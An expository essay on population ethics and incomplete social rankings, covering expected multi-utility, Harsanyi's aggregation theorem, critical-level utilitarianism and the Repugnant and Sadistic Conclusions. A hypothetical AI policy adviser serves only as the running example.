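# Incomplete social preferences over populations of different sizes, and their use in AI decisions

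## Populations, lotteries and rankings with gaps

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. These comparisons matter for policy. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, point to falling birth rates and projections that the world population will peak and then shrink, with effects on economic growth and the climate. They also describe a now common approach in the field, on which some populations of different sizes are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

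Suppose an AI system must recommend one of three policies to a government. The policies differ in how many people will live and in how well their lives will go.

| Policy | People | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| B | 150 | 15 | 2,250 | 15 |
| C | 150 | 12 | 1,800 | 12 |

By total welfare the order is B, A, C. By average welfare it is A, B, C. A system built to maximise the total would recommend B, and a system built to maximise the average would recommend A, though neither would ever recommend C. (The economists and philosophers whose theorems bear on this choice wrote about social planners. The AI adviser is an application of their work.)

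The two criteria disagree only because the populations differ in size. An average is a total divided by the number of people, so when two populations are the same size, as B and C are, the one with the higher total also has the higher average. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treats the total and the average as interchangeable for most purposes for this reason, and names the analysis of population policies as the exception.

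Once population sizes vary, the disagreement between total and average views can grow without limit. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) imagine ten billion people at welfare 1. One option raises all of them to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates some number of new people at 1.5. The second option has the higher total once it creates more than about 6.7 billion people, and its lead grows with each person added. But its average stays below 1.5 no matter how many people it creates, so someone who ranks options by average welfare will always prefer to help the existing people.

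### Outcomes, lotteries and rankings

Lederman and colleagues define an *outcome* as a list of everyone who exists and the lifetime welfare of each person. The list is finite and includes at least one person. Two outcomes with the same people and the same lifetime welfare for each count as the same outcome, even if their laws or art differ. A *welfare level* is a number for how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. By convention, 0 marks a *neutral life*, which is neither good nor bad for that person. This convention leaves open whether adding a neutral life makes the world better, worse or neither, which is a moral question about outcomes and one of the main things in dispute.

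Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that a sum of well-being makes sense only if one can compare different people's well-being and say by how much one person is better off than another. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that both are possible.

A *lottery* is a finite list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. A plan with a 50% chance of ending in A and a 50% chance of ending in C is a lottery, and so is A with probability one. Lotteries matter to a decision-maker because policies seldom have certain results. They also matter to the theory because principles about risk restrict how one can rank outcomes that involve no risk.

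The basic relation is "at least as good as". Two conditions apply to it. It is *reflexive*, meaning that everything is at least as good as itself, and *transitive*: if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Three further relations follow from it:

- p is *better* than q when p is at least as good as q and q is not at least as good as p.
- p and q are *equally good* when each is at least as good as the other.
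- p and q are *incomparable* when neither is at least as good as the other.

A ranking with no incomparable pairs is *complete*. A ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable is *incomplete*, or partial.

Even a very cautious ranking will put B above C. Lederman and colleagues assume that, for the same people, an outcome is better if someone has more welfare and nobody has less. They also assume that, between outcomes with equal numbers of people, it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. B and C each contain 150 people, and may have none in common. The second assumption implies that C is as good as an outcome in which B's people live at 12, and the first implies that this outcome is worse than B. This argument does not apply to A and B, because 50 of the people in B have no counterpart in A.

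### Telling a tie from a gap

Someone who cannot say which of two options is better may not regard them as equally good. If they did, they would prefer either option once it was slightly improved, but people can remain unable to choose even after such an improvement.

One simple partial ranking counts an outcome as at least as good as another exactly when its total and its average are both at least as high. On this ranking, A and B are both better than C, but they are unranked against each other because B has the higher total and A the higher average. A slightly improved policy, A+, under which the 100 people live at 20.1, is better than A. But A+ and B are still unranked, because A+ has the higher average while its total of 2,010 is below B's 2,250.

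The improvement would have broken a real tie. Measured by total welfare alone, A is as good as a policy D with 125 people at 16, since both totals are 2,000. A+ then beats D by ten units, and any improvement to A, however tiny, would have been enough. This follows in general from transitivity. If A+ is better than A, and A and D are equally good, then A+ is at least as good as D. If D were also at least as good as A+, then A, being as good as D, would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is better than A. So A+ is better than D.

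The test can rule out equality but can't confirm it. If slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other, the original options were not equally good. If it does, they may have been equally good, or they may have been incomparable but near the edge of a gap. In the simple ranking above, 100 people at 22.49 are incomparable with B because their total of 2,249 is one unit too low. Raising each person by 0.02 brings the total to 2,251, which makes this option better than B.

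Philosophers call this test the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, yet a slightly better legal career would not clearly be better than the musical one. Versions of the argument about preferences go back at least to the 1950s.

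Philosophers disagree about what explains a gap. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Some philosophers think there is an answer that we may be unable to find. Others think that neither artist was more creative and that they were not equally creative. A third group thinks "better" is vague, which leaves it indeterminate how the two compare. Chang proposes that, besides being better, worse or equal, one item can be "on a par" with another, meaning that they differ in value but neither is better. She would therefore object to calling every unranked pair incomparable, since on her view items on a par are comparable. The formal definition is broader than her usage and applies whatever explains the gap. The explanation still affects what an adviser should do about a gap, because more research could in principle remove ignorance but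 not parity.

The argument is disputed, and its weak point is the premise that the improved option, A+, is not better than B. Someone who doesn't know how A compares with B will also fail to see that A+ is better than B, even if it is. The test detects gaps in a ranking someone has written down, as in the total-and-average example, but it is weaker evidence that the truth about value has gaps.

### Comparing prospects under risk

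Some lotteries are easy to rank without knowing anyone's attitude to risk. Consider three prospects for one person who is certain to exist, each decided by a fair coin toss. Prospect X gives welfare 20 on heads and 10 on tails, Y gives 10 on heads and 16 on tails, and Z gives 14 either way.

| Chance of welfare of at least | 10 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
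| Y | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Z | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

X *stochastically dominates* Y, meaning that X offers at least as high a chance as Y of reaching every level of welfare, and a higher chance of reaching some level. This is true even though the person does worse under X than under Y if the coin lands tails, because stochastic dominance depends only on the chance of each result, not on which side of the coin brings it.

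Z offers a better chance than X of reaching 14 but a worse chance of reaching 20, so neither stochastically dominates the other. Choosing between them requires a view about how much a chance of a very good life is worth, which stochastic dominance does not provide. On its own, stochastic dominance is therefore an incomplete ranking. Lederman and colleagues use it only to test when a person's prospects have improved.

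### Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population

The best-known argument for ranking outcomes by a sum is a theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published long before the present debate about gaps. It concerns a fixed group of people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state it in terms of what is good for each person and what is good overall, and suppose that both kinds of ranking obey the four axioms of expected utility theory:

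- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*, as defined above.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how they rank.
- *Continuity*: if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse than q.

A further premise, the ex-ante Pareto principle, links what is good for individuals to what is good overall. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" refers to people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves.

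It follows that each person can be given a utility scale such that one lottery is better than another exactly when its sum of expected utilities is higher. Harsanyi's original version assumed a weaker link between individual and social preferences, and he noted that ruling out negative weights for some people's utilities requires an extra postulate.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example of two people dividing fruit to show how addition follows from premises that don't include it. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Give "both get bananas" a social value of 1 and "both get coconuts" a value of 0, and let x be the unknown social value of Ann getting an apple while Bob gets a strawberry. In one coin flip, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut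 and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both flips, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so the flips are equally good by the Pareto principle. The value of the first flip is half of x. The value of the second is half the social value of Ann getting an apple while Bob gets a coconut, plus half the social value of Bob getting a strawberry while Ann gets a coconut. So x is the sum of those two social values.

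This method depends on completeness. The utility of Bob's strawberry is the chance of a banana in the gamble between a banana and a coconut that is exactly as good for him as the strawberry. Suppose Bob's ranking had a gap, so that the strawberry was better than any gamble with less than a 40% chance of a banana, worse than any with more than 60%, and incomparable with everything between. Then no single number could represent the strawberry's utility. Harsanyi took the axioms from the economist Jacob Marschak, and remarked in a note that complete ordering is necessary for even an ordinal utility function, which records only order. Any two numbers stand in some order, so a ranking that follows one list of numbers cannot have gaps. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state that among rankings that satisfy the remaining axioms (with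 a slightly stronger form of continuity), a single utility function can represent exactly the complete ones.

Amartya Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that something is missing. The theorem adds up *utilities*, and utility may be a curved function of welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people at 5 each have a utility sum of about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have a sum of about 3.2, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. A function of this shape gives extra weight to the worse off. Economists therefore speak of *generalised* utilitarianism, which adds up f(u) for each person, where u is the person's welfare and f can be any increasing function.

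The restriction to a fixed population is the larger limitation for an adviser choosing between A and B. The Pareto principle compares how good two lotteries are for each person, but 50 of the people who would live under B have no welfare level under A to compare.

A *critical level* is the welfare level at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. In Tarsney and Thomas's formula, critical-level utilitarianism subtracts this level from each person's welfare before summing. The subtraction doesn't change how populations of equal size rank against each other, but it can reverse the ranking of populations of different sizes. Total utilitarianism is the special case in which the critical level is 0.

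Harsanyi's approach can be extended to populations of different sizes in three ways. The first ranks every pair of policies using a single critical level, and accepts whatever that level implies about very large populations of barely good lives. The second holds that no single level is correct. It ranks outcomes using a range of levels and treats two outcomes as incomparable when levels within the range disagree, which is a case of judging options by a set of utility functions instead of one. The third, more radical position keeps a partial ranking and drops Independence, so mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change how they rank.

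## Representing an incomplete ranking by a set of utility functions

Doubts about completeness are almost as old as expected utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the theory's axioms, thought it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) held that all the axioms describe real people badly, but that completeness is also hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose. He dropped the axiom and looked for the parts of the theory that hold without it.

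His answer was a single utility function that respects the ranking in one direction. If p is better than q, then p has the higher expected value, and if they are equally good, their expected values are equal. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, explains the attraction: someone who maximises such a function never picks an option when a better one is available. (One theorem in the 1962 paper was false as stated. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, showed that it holds under a stronger Archimedean assumption, or when finitely many linear functions define the ranking.)

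A single function can't show which options are incomparable, however. Gorno and Monteiro (2021) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that two options with the same value may be equally good or incomparable, and the function doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, which a journal published in 2004, replaced the single function with a set. They kept reflexivity, transitivity, Independence and a continuity condition, and proved that for every such ranking there is a set Φ of utility functions such that

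p is at least as good as q ⇔ Σ p(x)φ(x) ≥ Σ q(x)φ(x) for every φ in Φ.

Here p(x) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x, so each sum is an expected value. This representation is called *expected multi-utility*. Each function in Φ ranks all lotteries, but the overall ranking leaves two lotteries unranked when the functions disagree about which is better. If Φ contains only one function, the ranking is complete and the representation reduces to classical expected utility.

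### Two functions and three prizes

The policies A, B and C can serve as prizes. At a critical level of 0, their values are their total welfare: 2,000, 2,250 and 1,800. At a critical level of 8, their values are 1,200, 1,050 and 600. Subtracting a constant from all of a function's values, or dividing them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected value. So, for each critical level, we can subtract C's value from all three values and divide the results by 50.

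| Utility function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (critical level 0) | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| u₈ (critical level 8) | 12 | 9 | 0 |

Both functions put A and B above C. They disagree about A and B, which are therefore incomparable.

The same test applies to lotteries. An even chance of A or C is worth 2 under u₀ and 6 under u₈, so B is better than that gamble. B remains better until the chance of A passes 75%, after which the two are incomparable. An even chance of A or B is worth 6.5 under u₀ and 10.5 under u₈, so it is incomparable with both A and B.

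The utility function with a critical level of 5 assigns 9 to both A and B, and 0 to C. It is of Aumann's kind because it assigns one population a higher value than another whenever u₀ and u₈ both do. But used alone, it wrongly implies that A and B are equally good.

### What the axioms forbid

To obtain such a set for lotteries over populations, Lederman and colleagues use three axioms in addition to reflexivity and transitivity.

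*Strong Independence* is the two-way form of the Independence axiom. For any r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, p is at least as good as q if and only if the mixture αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r. Suppose a coin toss will lead to r if it lands tails, whatever we choose now. Our choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so the tails branch should not affect the comparison. The axiom also applies to incomparable options. Since A and B are incomparable, an even chance of A or C must be incomparable with an even chance of B or C. (The first lottery is worth 2 under one utility function and 6 under the other, while the second is worth 4.5 under both.) McCarthy and colleagues note that the axiom would be implausible for mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, where the ingredients affect each other in the cup. The outcomes of a lottery cannot affect each other in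 this way, because they never occur together. Some defenders of incomplete rankings still reject the axiom, for reasons discussed in a later section.

*Mixture Continuity*: if αp + (1−α)r is better than q for every α above 0, however small, then r is at least as good as q. (The working paper by Lederman and colleagues prints p in place of r at the end, which would make the axiom empty.)

*Archimedeanness* is the condition called Continuity in Harsanyi's theorem. It requires that if q is worse than p but better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

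The two continuity axioms both exclude differences in value that are infinitely small compared with others. For example, suppose a health planner ranks plans by expected deaths and uses cost only to break ties. Plans q and r both lead to 10 deaths, but q costs £1 million and r costs £2 million, so r is worse. Mixing r with any chance, however small, of a plan that leads to 9 deaths gives a plan better than q, which violates Mixture Continuity. Archimedeanness also fails, because a plan that leads to 11 deaths is worse than r, and mixing q with any chance of it, however small, gives a plan worse than r. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) shows that layered rankings of this kind become possible if one keeps Strong Independence but gives up continuity altogether.

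The case of three prizes, A, B and C, illustrates how the axioms produce utility functions. Moving from one lottery over these prizes to another changes the chance of A by some amount a, the chance of B by some amount b, and the chance of C by −(a + b). Strong Independence implies that whether the new lottery is at least as good as the old one depends only on a and b. To see why, suppose p is at least as good as q, and p′ differs from q′ by the same a and b as p differs from q. Then an even mixture of p and q′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of q and p′. By the axiom, p mixed with q′ is at least as good as q mixed with q′. So q mixed with p′ is at least as good as q mixed with q′, and by the axiom's other direction p′ is at least as good as q′.

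Every change is therefore a point (a, b) on a plane. A change is acceptable if it leads to something at least as good. Combining two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change, and so does scaling one up or down, so the acceptable changes fill a wedge with its tip at zero. Mixture Continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. Each edge lies on a line through zero, and each line corresponds to a utility function. In the example, the wedge contains the points where both 4a + 9b ≥ 0 and 12a + 9b ≥ 0, and the coefficients are the values of A and B under u₀ and u₈. If the ranking were complete, every change or its reverse would be acceptable. The wedge would then be a half-plane, which has one edge and needs only one utility function.

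### The trouble with Archimedeanness

For complete rankings, Archimedeanness follows from the other two axioms. Suppose p is better than q and q is better than r, but no mixture of p and r is better than q. By completeness, q is at least as good as every such mixture. The mixtures approach p as the chance of r shrinks to zero, so by continuity q is at least as good as p, which contradicts the assumption. Without completeness the first step fails, because a mixture that is not better than q may be incomparable with it. Lederman and colleagues therefore impose Archimedeanness directly.

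Archimedeanness is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Let L be a lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C. It is worth 3 under u₀ and 9 under u₈, so B is better than L, and L is better than C. Archimedeanness then requires some mixture of B and C to be better than L. But B and L are both worth 9 under u₈, so any mixture with a chance of C is worth less than L under u₈ and therefore isn't better than L.

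The problem is general. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, prove that under all three axioms, if A is comparable with C, and C with B, then A is comparable with B. Two incomparable options could therefore never both be better than some third option, or both be worse than one. In the picture of the wedge, a change along an edge makes things better, and Archimedeanness requires that a slightly different change also make things better, but a change just outside the wedge doesn't. The conflict disappears only if moving along the edge makes things neither better nor worse, as with a half-plane.

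So the axioms that Lederman and colleagues list rule out most of the incompleteness that their framework is meant to describe, including the gap between A and B. They still allow some gaps, such as those in a ranking that compares lotteries only when their expected numbers of people are equal. That ranking satisfies all three axioms, but it can't even put A above C.

The error is in the choice of axioms and is easy to repair. It doesn't affect the population theorem, whose proof starts from expected multi-utility itself. The result that Lederman and colleagues cite, by McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), requires only Strong Independence, Mixture Continuity and *countable domination*, which is weaker than Archimedeanness. One improvement dominates another if some finite number of repetitions of the first would amount to at least as much as the second. Countable domination holds if there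 is a countable list of improvements such that every improvement in the ranking is dominated by one on the list. In the example, the list needs only one entry, the step from C to B, because it gains 9 under both functions and enough repetitions of it will exceed any finite gain. The same holds when the prizes are all possible populations and the critical levels are 0 and 8.

### Two meanings of "better"

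B and L have the same value under u₈, and B has the higher value under u₀. Whether B counts as better depends on the definition of strict preference.

Lederman and colleagues call p better than q when p's expected value is at least as high as q's under every function and higher under at least one. This follows from the usual definition of "better", and it makes B better than L. On a stricter reading, p's expected value must be higher under every function. B is then not better than L, because the two tie under at least one function.

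The difference concerns only the edges of the wedge, but it determines which continuity axiom can hold. On the demanding reading, B is better than every gamble between A and C with less than a 75% chance of A, but incomparable to the gamble with exactly a 75% chance. That violates Mixture Continuity. However, every strict preference survives any small enough change in the lotteries. Evren characterises rankings of this type, and observes that they can't satisfy the continuity condition of Dubra and colleagues unless they have no strict preferences or no gaps.

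Evren prefers the demanding reading because it makes a ranking easier to use. On the weaker reading, B is better than L, but someone choosing between them by maximising u₈ alone might choose L. If every function respects every strict preference, maximising any one of them never leads to choosing an option when a better one is available. He compares his version to a single person with several selves, any of whom might make the choice, and the version of Dubra and colleagues to a coalition that acts only by the Pareto rule.

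We can get part of this advantage without changing the ranking. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Gorno (2017) proved in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that the rankings Dubra and colleagues studied always have a second representation, in which every function respects strict preference. In the example, we can replace u₀ and u₈ with the functions for all critical levels strictly between 0 and 8. Each of these functions gives B a higher value than L, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. But the new set excludes its endpoints, and Evren warns that with such sets some undominated options may not maximise any of the functions.

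### When a suitable set exists

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues covers prizes that form a compact metric space, such as all welfare levels from 0 to 100. Their continuity condition is fairly strong. If a sequence of pairs of lotteries converges, and the first lottery in each pair is at least as good as the second, the same must hold for the limiting pair. They left open the case of lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from an arbitrary set, the kind used in population ethics.

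*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti 2022) shows that if the number of prizes is finite or countably infinite, a ranking has an expected multi-utility representation if and only if it is reflexive and transitive, and satisfies both Independence and a version of the same condition on sequences. If there are uncountably many prizes, some rankings meet all these conditions but have no such representation.

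That matters here because Lederman and colleagues let each person's welfare be any real number, which makes the set of outcomes uncountable. Leonetti's negative result is consistent with the theorem of McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas. Leonetti's condition on sequences implies Mixture Continuity, so the rankings in the counterexamples would have a representation if they also satisfied countable domination. They have none, so they must violate countable domination. McCarthy and colleagues prove that Mixture Continuity is not enough for a representation when the space of lotteries has uncountably many dimensions. In such a space, the set of acceptable changes can contain the end point of every line segment whose other points all lie in it, and there can still be an unacceptable change that no utility function separates from that set.

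Deriving expected multi-utility for populations with real-valued welfare therefore requires countable domination or a substitute for it. If a planner records welfare to a fixed number of decimal places, there are only countably many outcomes, and Strong Independence and Mixture Continuity are sufficient.

### What the set does and does not describe

Many different sets of utility functions represent the same ranking. With a critical level of 4, the policies are worth 8, 9 and 0, which are the averages of their values under u₀ and u₈. Whenever u₀ and u₈ rank two policies the same way, their average does too, so adding it to the set doesn't change the ranking. The same holds for adding the utility function for any other critical level between 0 and 8. McCarthy and colleagues give the general rule, an abstract version of the uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues. Two sets represent the same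 ranking exactly when they expand into the same larger set once we add every function that can be made from their members by adding constants, multiplying by positive numbers, summing functions and taking limits.

The number of functions therefore has no meaning of its own. The pair u₀ and u₈ doesn't imply that two people or two moral theories disagree, because three functions, or infinitely many, can represent the same ranking equally well. Leonetti mentions several situations that expected multi-utility can model: a person unsure of her future tastes, a group of agents who act only when they all agree, and a buyer who compares cars by price, safety and style. Lederman and colleagues consider another, in which the critical level is vague. The theorem applies equally to all these situations.

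The set also contains no probabilities. Anyone who wants to average over it has to supply both the weights and a scale on which to compare the functions. Suppose we treat u₀ and u₈ as two hypotheses, each with a 50% chance. The average is then 8 for A and 9 for B, so maximising it selects B. Doubling every value of u₈ leaves the unanimous ranking unchanged, but the averages become 14 for A and 13.5 for B, so maximising now selects A. One could reasonably reply that both functions measure welfare in the same unit, so doubling one of them is arbitrary. But the common unit comes from how the example was built, not from the axioms.

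## The case for one critical level and a complete ranking

A ranking that follows a single utility function has no gaps. The best-known candidate for populations of different sizes is *critical-level generalised utilitarianism*, which gives each outcome the value

Σ [f(uᵢ) − c].

The sum runs over everyone who exists, uᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare, f is a continuous increasing function, and c is a fixed number. One lottery is better than another if its expected value is higher.

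The function f determines how much priority the worse-off get. If f is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as welfare rises, like the square root's, the view is called *prioritarianism*. The number c determines which extra lives improve an outcome. It is on the scale of f, so if f is the square root and c is 3, adding someone at welfare 9 is neutral. Total utilitarianism has f(u) = u and c = 0.

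The choice of f also affects comparisons between populations of different sizes. Policy A has 100 people at a welfare level of 20, and policy B has 150 people at 15. The two policies tie at a critical level of 5 when f(u) = u, and at about 7.2 when f is the square root. A planner who sets the critical level at 6 will therefore choose A with the linear function and B with the square root, because the square root gives less weight to the difference between 15 and 20.

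Spears and Zuber (2021), in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, trace the approach to the economists Blackorby and Donaldson, who in 1984 derived an additive ranking without assumptions about risk. With Bossert, they extended it to lotteries in 1998 and wrote a book on it in 2005. Their main premise is *existence independence*, which means that the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on whether unaffected people, such as the long dead, ever existed. Average utilitarianism violates this premise because it implies that adding a child at welfare level 15 makes things better only if everyone else's average is below 15, which could depend on how well people lived in the Bronze Age.

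Existence independence also explains why the critical level is constant. Suppose that adding Eve to population P at some welfare level is neutral, and let Q be any separate population. Adding Eve at that level to P and Q together must also be neutral, because Q is unaffected. P is unaffected too, so we can remove it, and adding Eve to Q alone is neutral. A single neutral addition therefore determines the critical level for every population.

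### Additive value from dominance

The strongest recent argument for the formula starts from premises that look weaker. *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) introduces it with two lotteries that depend on a fair coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7 (Ann never exists) |
| G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1 (Ann never exists) |

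The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob is certain to exist, and has an even chance of 1 or 7 under F and of 1 or 9 under G. G therefore stochastically dominates F for him, so it seems that G should be better. But the expected average is 4 under F and only 3 under G, because Bob gets his good result under G when Ann also exists and lowers the average. A rule based only on the worst-off person also ranks F higher. So does a rule that gives better-off people less weight according to their rank, as an earlier version of the paper notes (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*). Critical-level generalised utilitarianism ranks G higher for every f and every c, since Ann's contribution cancels out and f(9) is greater than f(7).

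The theorem uses six axioms:

- *Completeness for sure outcomes*: the ranking of outcomes without risk has no gaps.
- *Anonymity*: it doesn't matter which people have which welfare levels.
- *Continuity*: for a fixed population, small changes in welfare never cause jumps in the ranking.
- *Egalitarian expansion*: there is some welfare level such that, if everyone lives at it, adding one more person at it is neutral.
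- *Statewise dominance*: if one lottery has an outcome at least as good as the other's however the uncertainty resolves, it is at least as good, and it is better if its outcome is better in some case.
- *Correlated stochastic dominance*: this covers lotteries like F and G, in which the same people exist in each state of the world and those who might not exist are unaffected. If some reshuffling of the equally likely states makes one lottery at least as good as the other for everyone who is certain to exist, it is at least as good overall. If it also makes someone better off in some state, it is better.

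The argument relies mostly on the two dominance axioms. It first uses them to show that unaffected people can't reverse a comparison. Suppose they could. Let u and v be two ways of distributing welfare within a group, with u at least as good as v if Ann also exists, but v better than u if Zoe exists instead. Now suppose a coin flip determines which of the two women exists.

| Lottery | Heads (Ann exists) | Tails (Zoe exists) |
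|---|---|---|
| L | u | u |
| M | v | u |
| N | u | v |

By statewise dominance, L is at least as good as M, and N is better than L, so N is better than M. But N is M with heads and tails swapped for the group, and the swap does not affect Ann or Zoe. Correlated stochastic dominance therefore implies that M and N are equally good, which is a contradiction. So v is not better than u when Zoe exists, and by completeness u is at least as good as v.

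This leads to the additive formula for outcomes without risk, and a second step extends it to lotteries. Suppose f(u) = u and the critical level is 5.

| Step | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | Ann 8, Bob 12 | Carl 10, Dina 7 |
| Add Carl and Dina at 5 on heads | Ann 8, Bob 12, Carl 5, Dina 5 | Carl 10, Dina 7 |
| Swap Carl's and Dina's results | Ann 8, Bob 12, Carl 10, Dina 7 | Carl 5, Dina 5 |

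The addition is neutral because 5 is the critical level. It also makes Carl and Dina certain to exist, so correlated dominance permits the swap. The original lottery was worth 10 on heads and 7 on tails. The final one is worth their sum, 17, on heads and 0 on tails. Once two lotteries have this form, statewise dominance ranks them by their sums.

The proof doesn't assume expected utility theory for society or individuals, so it doesn't need Independence as a premise. It also doesn't assume that individuals can rank all their own prospects, or compare anyone's existence with their non-existence. It avoids a common egalitarian objection to Harsanyi as well. Suppose one lottery gives Ann and Bob 1 each on heads and 0 each on tails, while another gives 1 to Ann alone on heads and 1 to Bob alone on tails. Each person's prospects are the same in both, but an egalitarian may prefer the lottery that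 never leaves one worse off than the other. Correlated dominance allows this preference, because turning one lottery into the other requires swapping the states for Bob but not for Ann. The six axioms together still make the lotteries equally good, so an egalitarian can accept any one of the axioms but has to reject at least one of them.

The important premise for the dispute about gaps is that the ranking of sure outcomes is complete. Gustafsson and colleagues assume this and derive a complete ranking of lotteries. A ranking that uses critical levels of 0 and 8 satisfies both dominance axioms but is incomplete. It also fails egalitarian expansion, since no single welfare level is neutral under both functions. Someone who believes in gaps can therefore accept the dominance argument and reject the conclusion.

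They defend the assumption partly on the grounds that economists routinely compare populations of different sizes. They also note that incomplete rankings tend to lead to inconsistent choices over time, or to sequences of trades that leave the agent worse off. Their third reason is that gaps in the ranking would stop climate mitigation from being preferable to a large rise in temperature, because different people would exist in each case. This third reason overstates the problem for views with several critical levels, which rank any two populations of equal size, whoever belongs to them, and can often rank populations of different sizes too. For example, with critical levels of 0 and 8, A was better than C despite having 50 fewer people.

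Lederman and colleagues reach a single critical level without assuming completeness, by adding an axiom called Negative Dominance, which a later section examines.

Spears and Zuber derive the same formula in three further ways. They assume from the start that society maximises the expected value of some function, so completeness is again a premise, this time for lotteries as well as outcomes. Their most distinctive axiom concerns people who might exist. Suppose one possible person would live at 2 and another at 1, and a planner can give one of them a 50% chance of existing and the other a 25% chance. The axiom requires giving the higher chance to the person who would live at 2. Although this sounds hard to deny, a view that counts inequality as bad may favour giving that person the lower chance if they might exist alongside someone at 1. The critical level doesn't affect the choice, since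 the expected number of people is the same either way.

Existence independence permits rules that multiply people's contributions instead of adding them. In another of their arguments, Spears and Zuber exclude such rules by assuming neutrality towards risk in population size. Under this premise, if everyone would live at the same level, ten billion people are as good as an even chance of five or fifteen billion. Someone who thinks it especially important to avoid a very small future population will reject that premise.

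### The Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions

None of these theorems determines c, and every choice has a drawback. The *Repugnant Conclusion*, named by the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies it. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while eleven trillion people at 0.1 have a total of 1.1 trillion, so the second population ranks higher. Making f concave changes how large the second population must be, but the conclusion still follows.

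Raising the critical level to 8 blocks this, because each life at 0.1 now subtracts 7.9 and no number of them can outweigh the smaller population. But adding good lives below 8 also makes things worse. Adding 100 people at 7 changes the value by −100, while adding five people at −10 changes it by −90. It would therefore be better to create five people with bad lives than 100 people with good ones, an implication known as the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

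Strictly, any critical level above 0 has this implication, because adding enough people with good lives just below the level is worse than adding one person with a bad life. If the level is 0.01, those good lives are so close to neutral that the result may not seem troubling. But lives at 0.1 are then above the level, and enough of them will again outweigh ten billion excellent lives. A negative level is worse still, because if the level is −5, 530 billion people with bad lives at −3 are better than ten billion people at 100.

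Some defenders of a single level accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives several arguments for it and argues that the case against it rests on an intuition that several factors may distort. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, list some possible factors. People have a poor grasp of very large numbers and of how small amounts add up. They may also picture themselves in the populations they compare, or imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one.

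That paper is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the Repugnant Conclusion, and that other properties of a theory may prove decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion would be an advantage. The statement weakens one objection to setting c at 0 without showing that 0 is correct. It does not help defend a positive level, which entails the Sadistic Conclusion.

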